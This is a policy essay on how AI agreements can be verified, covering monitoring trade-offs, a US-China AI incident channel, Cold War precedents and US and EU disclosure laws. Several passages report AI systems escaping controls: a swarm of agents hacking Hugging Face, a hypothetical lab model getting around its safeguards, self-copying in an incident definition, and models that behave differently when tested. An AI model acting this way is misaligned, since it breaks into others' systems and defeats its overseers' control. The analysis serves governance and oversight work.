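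AI speeds this up, in his view, because the software that finds a forbidden run in a mass of data can also find secrets there. Even a series of bare statements that a laboratory is complying may reveal the timing of its experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, hiring records and power use figures. The inspected country also has to consider what a future system could extract from data its rival stores today. Better monitoring might therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

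A better monitor brings the two sides closer to agreement only if it reduces the access the Verifier needs by more than it reduces the access the Prover will tolerate. On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, the Verifier might need 60 while the Prover tolerates 50. A better monitor cuts the Verifier's need to 40. If the Prover, alarmed by the monitor's other abilities, now tolerates only 45, an agreement has become possible. If the Prover tolerates only 30, the two sides are as far apart as before. Daley has shown that improvements in monitoring can cancel their own benefit, but he offers no measurements to suggest that they usually do.

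The history of nuclear arms control suggests that governments can break such a cycle, though sometimes slowly. As Daley himself recounts, scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed inspections on Soviet and American territory. But when Moscow accepted in principle the far-reaching inspections Washington had been demanding, Washington scaled back its proposal, partly to keep Soviet inspectors out of sensitive American sites.

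Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about AI than Daley. He concludes that, with the right preparations, the foreseeable problems of checking AI would be about as manageable as those nuclear negotiators overcame. One preparation he calls for is a way to inspect chips while keeping what their owners use them for confidential.

This test depends on whether a monitor can extract proof of compliance and nothing else. Daley calls this property *filterability* and wants the party under inspection to be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Harack and colleagues propose that data centres install measuring hardware that can do only a narrow set of tasks. The measurements would go to a separate data centre that both sides have examined and that can process them without revealing the underlying secrets. Daley notes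 that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which falls far short of withstanding a hostile state across an entire agreement. Even a filter that works cannot stop a government from combining what it learns through monitoring with intelligence from other sources.

His cycle is therefore a serious risk for clauses about activity inside data centres that also do secret work. The risk is much smaller where the evidence is already public, or where a company's own government does the checking and doesn't pass the details to a foreign rival. He also assumes that both countries want the agreement. If one of them expects a lasting advantage from being first, better filters won't persuade it to join.

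### Five families of agreement

Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify different AI agreements, both now and after five years of serious work. They sorted the agreements into five families.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
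| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" concern what happens after a transfer. A state that sends chips abroad can confirm that they arrived, but it must judge whether the risk of misuse is tolerable. Pooled projects score better because the institutions that run them normally give members enough information to see where the resources went. Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community as an example, which handled materials important to its members' prosperity and security.

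The largest change is in the rules on data centres, which go from unverifiable to verifiable. Harack and colleagues reach that rating on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't ignore the small ones.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of computing produces far more capable systems.
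- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that work in detail.

If any of these turns out to be too pessimistic, the task gets easier. The rating is still a forecast about equipment that somebody has to develop and install, and it doesn't cover whether governments will make the effort. Five years could also be longer than the agreement lasts. In Gan's illustrative model of a pause, cooperation could last less than 19 months, so the work would have to begin years before anyone signed.

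NIPP, an American think tank on defence policy, objects to the whole approach. It argues that methods designed for counting and capping weapons don't suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology whose strategic importance lies in industrial competition over chips, factories, skilled people and energy. The objection is weaker against a narrow promise, such as declaring training runs above a certain size, than against an attempt to limit a country's AI as a whole. But as Daley concedes, a limit on training runs covers only an indicator of capability. Models can also become more capable by doing more computing when they answer, which involves no new training run to detect.

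### Rules that nobody can check

AI-enabled weapons get the worst rating because they combine nearly every difficulty. They move, so no inspector can watch them continuously, and armies keep their workings secret. The features that matter also can't be seen from outside.

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25, which had the same first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the missile's canister. But no instrument can measure from outside whether a drone will wait for a human order before it fires. Two physically identical drones can run different software, and their owner can replace the software after the inspector leaves.

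In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes the declaration and describes it as short of a formal agreement. The declaration fails both parts of the second test. It doesn't define control, so it is unclear whether an officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would count as having it. The evidence that could settle the question is in nuclear launch procedures, which are among the last things a state would show a rival.

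The failure is less serious if neither leader wants to break the promise. Few heads of government would want to hand such a decision to software, and by the first test, a clause that everyone prefers to keep needs no verification. But fear of a surprise attack can change that preference. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that a few officers could order a retaliatory strike if such an attack had killed the leadership, and it kept the system secret for years. A state with the same fear might be tempted to replace the officers with software.

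Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on the statement with official talks about military uses of AI, which could at least establish what each government means by human control. Until then, neither should relax any precaution because of the statement.

### A secret weapons programme and a fleet of oil tankers

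The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly an unverified promise can fail. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president,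 admitted the violation in 1992.

A treaty without inspections had looked acceptable to American officials because they saw little military value in these weapons and wrongly assumed that Soviet planners valued them no more highly. Inspections might not have exposed the Soviet programme, because biological weapons work is so hard to tell from ordinary research and industry, but they would have made it riskier to hide. The convention's members have never agreed on an inspection system.

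Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability, then pump it out, along with leftover oil, before loading again. One set of international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Another required equipment such as separate tanks for the seawater. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that many tankers ignored the discharge limits while nearly all installed the equipment. Differences between countries can't easily explain this, because both sets of rules applied to the same industry and the same governments. Cost can't easily explain it either, because the equipment rules were more expensive to follow.

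The difference lay largely in who could see a breach, and when. To prove an illegal discharge, someone had to find an oil slick on the open sea, link it to one ship and persuade a government to prosecute. Missing equipment was visible in any port. An owner who wanted to omit the equipment also needed a shipyard to build the tanker, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it, and each had reasons to refuse. Ports gained the right to detain ships that broke the equipment rules, and detention immediately cost the owner money.

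For AI, this favours clauses about equipment that stays in place over clauses about conduct that leaves no trace. A promise to fit a tamper-resistant meter to every large cluster of chips is easier to check than a promise never to run a certain computation on them, and chip makers, insurers and cloud companies could refuse to deal with anyone who had not fitted one. But an engineer can switch off a monitoring program in seconds, whereas a shipowner could not easily remove a tanker's extra tanks after an inspection. An equipment rule for AI would therefore have to require companies to keep the equipment running as well as buy it.

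## Sharing information and reporting incidents

Promises to share information do badly on the second test because a missing report, unlike a missing meter, is invisible. Many of them still work because they do well on the first test. A party usually gains little by keeping quiet, and doing so is sometimes dangerous.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Within a week, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

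The American and Chinese accounts differ in emphasis. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's Foreign Ministry kept the term "artificial intelligence" and said only that it respected the American wording. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting adds that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. The American passages quoted in War on the Rocks (2026) cover only the dialogue and the channel.

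The two sides also seem to count the meetings differently. China's Ministry of Commerce says that He and Bessent held the first session in September, within the trade talks they already lead, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* says the US administration views the November talks as the first, although the White House had written of a "next exchange". Holding the AI talks within the trade talks might matter more than the count, because a tariff dispute could then interrupt both.

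In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* notes that he did not commit to limiting the technology. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

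Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Earlier announcements had not settled the alert threshold, the staffing or the response, so anyone planning to rely on the channel would first need to check whether that round did.

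### What a channel needs in place of verification

War on the Rocks describes the dialogue and the channel as *confidence-building measures*, usually voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without restricting what they may build. Such measures can work without inspectors but still need practical arrangements. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the channel does not require the two countries to trust each other first. He wants it to have designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures.

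The parties first need a definition of an incident. "Serious" leaves the decision to the sender, who may have reasons to find an incident unserious. One possible definition is:

> Each party will notify the other when it has reason to believe that an AI system developed or run on its territory has, without its operator's authorisation, entered computer systems on the other's territory or copied itself to computers its operator does not control.

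Engineers in both countries could recognise these events. The reporting period starts when there is "reason to believe" one has occurred, even if nobody has established the cause. The definition excludes attacks that a government ordered, because no government would report them.

A deadline for governments to warn each other works only if companies report incidents to their own governments quickly. If Washington promised to warn Beijing within 24 hours of learning about an incident, but an American company had the 15 days that Anthropic's framework would allow to tell Washington, the warning could arrive more than two weeks late without anyone breaking a rule. The parties could instead require companies to send their government a short notice within hours, governments to do the same for each other, and both to follow with a fuller account. The Straits Times notes that the proposed system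 has so far left out private companies.

Contacts have to be offices staffed day and night, with the authority to wake a minister. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. An agreement can therefore set a time limit for acknowledging a message as well as for sending one. The US and China also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so an AI agreement should specify which messages go through military channels instead.

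Authentication matters because a forged warning could start the crisis that the channel exists to prevent. War on the Rocks recounts that in the spring of 2026 a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. A digital signature prevents the simplest forgeries. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes even one character in transit. The governments would need to exchange their public keys in person, or a forger could supply a false one.

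Regular tests find disconnected phone numbers, expired keys and unstaffed desks. If faults arise at random times, they go unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average, which is half an hour with hourly tests and six months with annual ones. Missing a test is also a breach that the other side sees immediately, so testing is the only duty in such an agreement that needs no separate verification.

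### Why a party might stay silent

Whether a party reports a particular incident depends on four things:

- b is what it gains if the other side knows, for example because the other side won't mistake an accident for an attack.
- p is the chance that the other side would find out anyway.
- D is the extra damage it suffers if the other side discovers that it hid the incident.
- c is the cost of reporting, including embarrassment, legal liability and anything the report reveals about its capabilities.

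It does better by reporting when

b + pD > c

Suppose an American company's AI agent has broken into a Chinese power company. With invented values of b = 5, p = 0.8, D = 3 and c = 4, b + pD is 7.4, which is greater than c, so Washington reports the incident. The result changes if an unreleased model got around its controls inside a laboratory before engineers stopped it. China has noticed nothing and has nothing to misread, so b is 0 and p is perhaps 0.1. With the same D and c, b + pD is only 0.3, so Washington does not report the incident.

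A channel without verification will therefore carry mostly reports of incidents that cross borders and that the other side was likely to notice. Many incidents that stay inside a laboratory will go unreported, including some that would give the earliest warning of a dangerous ability. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was hard to hide because it had an outside victim. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own machines, the company could have kept the incident secret much more easily, and it would have had a reason to, since a full report would have shown rivals how well its agents can coordinate.

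Protecting those who report problems can encourage more reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots and removed the names before sharing them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A government could offer its AI companies similar protection and would then have more information to share. This approach hardly works between rival states, because neither can promise to disregard what it learns about the other's capabilities.

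Receivers also have to interpret silence correctly. Suppose a government puts the chance of a serious incident in a rival's laboratories this year at 30%, and the year passes without a report. If it thinks the rival reports nine incidents in ten, it should lower its estimate to about 4%. If the rival reports only one in ten, the estimate should still be about 28%. A government that overestimates its rival's honesty by that much could relax precautions it still needs. If it treats silence as very weak evidence, an unverified channel can only add to what it knows.

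### Is the material authentic, complete and safe to share?

The two countries may exchange more than incident reports. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, and on models that may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

A signature shows who sent a document and that nobody has altered it, but not that its contents are true. The receiver can often check a technical method by using it, though. If Chinese researchers send a test that supposedly detects hidden behaviour, American researchers can train a small model with a known hidden behaviour and see whether the test detects it. This takes some computing time but no access to anything in China.

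Shared information may be incomplete. The same researchers might send a test that works but withhold their discovery that newer models can recognise it. To rule that out, the Americans would need to see the researchers' laboratory records, which would turn a friendly exchange into an inspection. Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist on China, instead proposes "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin with limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and add to it over time. Both sides would then know from the start that the information was incomplete.

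The receiver may misuse shared information. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains expert questions and the correct answers. A full account of how an AI agent escaped its controls could help someone else's agent do the same. No check made when the information is shared can establish what the receiver will do with it later. Harack and colleagues describe this problem as the "political limits" on sharing knowledge.

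The United States and China are considerably suspicious of each other. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. China called the accusation groundless. Given this suspicion, a sender can protect itself mainly by choosing what to put in a warning. It can describe the affected systems, the time of the attack and the traces defenders can use to recognise it, but leave out the instructions that made the attack work.

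### What the Cold War record can show

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The next year, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, which was a text link, not a telephone. Operators at each end tested it every hour. According to War on the Rocks, the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation.

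In 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. He had good reason to tell the truth, and Soviet ships in the area could compare his message with what the aircraft did. The episode shows that leaders will use an existing channel when both fear a misunderstanding. It doesn't show that the hotline prevented a war, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

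In October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about cyber interference in the American election, so governments can evidently use an old channel for a new kind of message. But Obama was accusing Russia, not reporting an American accident, so the example provides little evidence about whether governments will admit to their own AI incidents.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required American and Soviet warships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and refrain from simulated attacks. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. When a ship broke the rules, the crew of the other ship saw it, and a collision would have endangered both crews. The agreement is good evidence that rivals can keep rules of conduct without inspectors when the other side sees each breach and the breach endangers the party that commits it. Few incidents inside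 an AI laboratory meet either condition.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange notifications. Since 2013 the centers have also handled crises in information technology, such as cyber incidents. Their long service shows that routine helps, since people who send ordinary notices every week know what to do with an urgent one. But it is poor evidence that unchecked notifications are truthful, because many of the notices concerned missiles covered by treaties with inspections, and satellites could observe much of what the notices described.

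The Vienna Document, which 56 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America adopted in its current form in 2011, provides for exchanges of information about armed forces and a limited number of inspections. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the border, and Russia did not answer. Russia invaded that month, and in 2023 it announced that it would stop sharing information under the document. War on the Rocks concludes that states can easily abandon such measures, and that a departure from expected behaviour can still serve as an early warning. Russia's refusal to answer in 2022 fits the second conclusion, although the troops themselves were a much stronger warning.

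Russia continued some exchanges. In the same year it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. An unannounced test launch could look like the start of an attack, so failing to announce one would endanger Russia itself. Troop data, by contrast, mainly helped its opponents. The notices that continued were those with a large b. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a warning that a runaway system is attacking the other country's networks.

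Four cases are too few to give a success rate, and historians are more likely to remember channels that leaders used than those that nobody answered. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Still, an unused channel does little harm if nobody relaxes a precaution because of it. At the Brookings discussion covered by China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said that arms control is not yet a suitable framework for AI, partly because the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data.

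### Sharing among companies

Companies exchange some of the same information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in AI models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

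The incentives to share differ a good deal between these subjects, and vulnerabilities are the easiest to share. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, often works on several companies' models, and a scandal at one company can damage the whole industry. The company that found the jailbreak loses little by warning the others, and they can easily check that the warning is genuine by trying the prompt on their own models, which takes minutes.

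A member could still receive warnings and share none. This free-riding is hard to detect, but it saves the company only staff time, and the others can send less to a member that never contributes. Sharing news of a theft or a failed safeguard is riskier, because competitors could use it to win customers and lawyers could use it in court. Warning others that an unreleased model can do something dangerous is harder still, because it also reveals the developer's progress to competitors.

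Competition law limits such exchanges too. Details of a flaw are fairly safe to share, but release dates, prices or development plans could help rivals coordinate against their customers. In 2015 the US Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. Congress did not have misbehaving AI models in mind, so lawyers could disagree over how much of the Forum's work the exemption covers.

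Nobody outside the Forum's membership can see whether its agreement works. A company can also comply fully without telling the public anything, so public reporting needs a separate commitment. The agreement covers only members, which in 2025 were six American companies. It therefore did not cover Chinese developers, even if one found a dangerous flaw in a widely used method.

### Can knowledge of a rival increase the danger?

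*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), models an AI race in which sharing more information can be harmful, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

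For two teams that each consider a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, the model gives these average risks of catastrophe:

| What each team knows | Capability ranges from 0 to 1 | Capability ranges from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In the column for capabilities from 0 to 1, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's are in identical positions, and each chooses a precaution level of s = 0.5. A team that knows only its own capability sets s at half that capability, so the strongest possible team takes the same precautions as a team that knows nothing, and every weaker team takes fewer. When both capabilities are known, the weaker team loses nothing by cutting its precautions almost to zero. The leader can then set s no higher than the size of its lead without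 risking defeat.

Disclosure therefore lowers the risk in a lopsided race and raises it in a close one. A leader with a capability of 0.9 that knows only its own strength chooses s = 0.45, which leaves a 55% risk. If it learns that its rival is at 0.2, it can raise s to 0.7, and the risk falls to 30%. If it learns that its rival is at 0.8, it cuts s to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. The United States and China look more like the close race. China Daily reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year.

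Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. But most of the increase in the table comes from teams learning their own capabilities, which real developers already know fairly well. Learning about a rival's capabilities adds between zero and about nine percentage points to the danger in these two examples. Much of that information is already public, since companies publish benchmark scores and sell access to their models. The simulated race also happens only once, so the analysis can't include the promises and punishments that might sustain an agreement.

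Most importantly, the model leaves out knowledge about safety. It assumes that a unit of precaution always reduces speed by the same amount. A shared method for containing AI agents could reduce that loss of speed for both sides, so each could take more precautions without falling behind. The objection is therefore strongest against reports that reveal how capable an unreleased AI model is, and weak against reports of a failed safeguard and its repair. Because an incident report can contain both kinds of information, an agreement can reduce the risk by requiring the sender to describe the failure, the systems affected and the remedy, but not test scores or the AI model's other abilities unless the receiver needs them to defend itself.

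## Publishing safety policies and reports

A promise to publish a document needs no inspectors, because anyone can see whether the document has been published. If a company promises to put its safety policy on its website by 1 March, a reader can look on 2 March. This check exposes no secrets beyond those in the document. By contrast, nobody outside a company can see that an incident report is missing.

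Promising to publish a safety policy is separate from promising to follow it. A policy may state that the company tests every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons and withholds any model that fails. Readers can confirm that the company wrote this, but they would need evidence from inside the company to confirm that its engineers ran the tests and its managers acted on the results. California's law on frontier AI requires both publication and compliance. Under Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

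### From voluntary pledges to disclosure laws

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*), to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect the *model weights*, the numbers set during training, which a thief could copy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticise the White House for creating no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept these promises. The commitments remained unmonitored after Biden's successor rescinded his executive order on AI, which they outlasted.

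In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, publish how it would stay below them, and share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies such as its home government. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compares these commitments with seven other policy frameworks and finds that most of the eight gave little detail about what the required documents should contain. A company could therefore keep a promise to publish by releasing a document that contains very little information.

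Publishing a safety framework became normal among the leading developers. But when California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, it found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The main instruments differ in what they make public and in what happens to a company that breaks them.

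| Instrument | What the public receives | What only officials receive | Largest penalty it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Reports on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | Whatever a company decides to share | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Risk thresholds and how the company applies them | Details too sensitive to publish | None |
| SB 53, California | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
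| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same, plus the company's main owners | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and a report on each model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, the security of its weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, though the law does not require the developer to hire any. With each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their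 results. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

New York copied much of this wording. One large difference, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office will receive the reports and can write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment greatly reduced the planned fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

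The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers of the most capable models send their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which can ask questions about them and sees more than the public does. Limiting publication makes sense for information that would help an attacker, but outsiders then have to rely on the AI Office to notice a weak report.

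The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy: companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies verify the claims. It adds that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The statute itself gives officials documents to read and a right to sue, but no right to test a model. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that go further, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

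A company can also comply fully with a disclosure law without reporting a major incident, such as a break-in that alarmed two governments. California's SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. Under the law, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm from a cyberattack generally counts only if it comes from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

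### Who should be told before training starts

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a model when they release the model, which may be months after training ended. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks "before and during training" as well. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, works out what a company could disclose at that stage, and to whom. He lists eight kinds of information, which fall into five groups by sensitivity.

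| Information | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| Which internal teams and outside bodies will evaluate the model, with what resources and how much time | The public. Companies usually name evaluators after training anyway |
| Expected dates, compute, training data and capability | The public, if the benefit to society outweighs the commercial harm. Otherwise the home government |
| How the company will watch for dangerous abilities during training | The public, except for details that reveal weaknesses |
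| Location, owner, energy source and computing power of the data centre | The public where this is safe. The home government gets the full account |
| Physical, personnel and computer security | The public learns whether security meets the company's commitments. The home government learns how |

Companies may object that disclosing their plans for training runs is a burden, or that it would help competitors. Belfield answers the first objection by saying that companies already have all the information, since nobody starts a very expensive training run without a plan. He takes the second more seriously, because start dates and compute can reveal a release date or a cost structure. Telling a government avoids most of that harm and raises fewer problems under competition law than telling a few rivals in private.

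A government can check several of these figures against one another. Suppose a company announces a 60-day run on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Multiplying chips, speed and time gives a maximum of about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company also declares a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it has left out some chips or made a mistake. Belfield extends the comparison to capability using *scaling laws*, the fairly regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data that go into it. If the declared inputs are far too large for the declared capability, a government has grounds to ask why. These checks would not catch a company that falsified every figure consistently.

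### How well companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

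The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The second figure can't be right, because with eleven zeros and no company above two thirds, the average could not exceed 20.8%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same zero as one that leaves them unguarded. Withholding details may be prudent, since a full description of the defences would help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

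The scores can also make companies look better than they are. Every company got credit for reporting its models' capabilities, which also promotes the models. Many got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta received a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them.

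*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose, not whether they complied with a pledge. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using public information and reports that some companies prepared for the index. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Scores fell partly because the 2025 edition made several indicators harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the fall also reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and how people use the finished models. This is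 a problem for any limit on training compute that would rely on voluntary figures.

Companies published far more about their safety tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure, so a truthful report of the score could still mislead.

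In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on their safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points out of a possible 4.3), and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best grade for sharing information was a B+, and the nine companies averaged about 1.6 points. For "existential safety", which concerns preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, no company did better than a D+, and the average was about 0.4. The comparison is rough, because the grades are expert judgements and the two subjects use different indicators, but it suggests that companies find it easier to describe their risks than to show that they are ready for them.

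The institute also lists companies' survey answers, so its evidence may go beyond public documents. But companies choose what to reveal in a survey, just as they do on their websites. None of the three studies can reliably distinguish a company that ignores its safety policy from one that follows it and says little.

### What makes a disclosure credible without an inspection

The threat of a penalty gives developers one reason to tell the truth. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misrepresenting how well they follow their own frameworks. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This protects honest mistakes, but it also gives developers a reason to use wording as vague as the White House Accord's.

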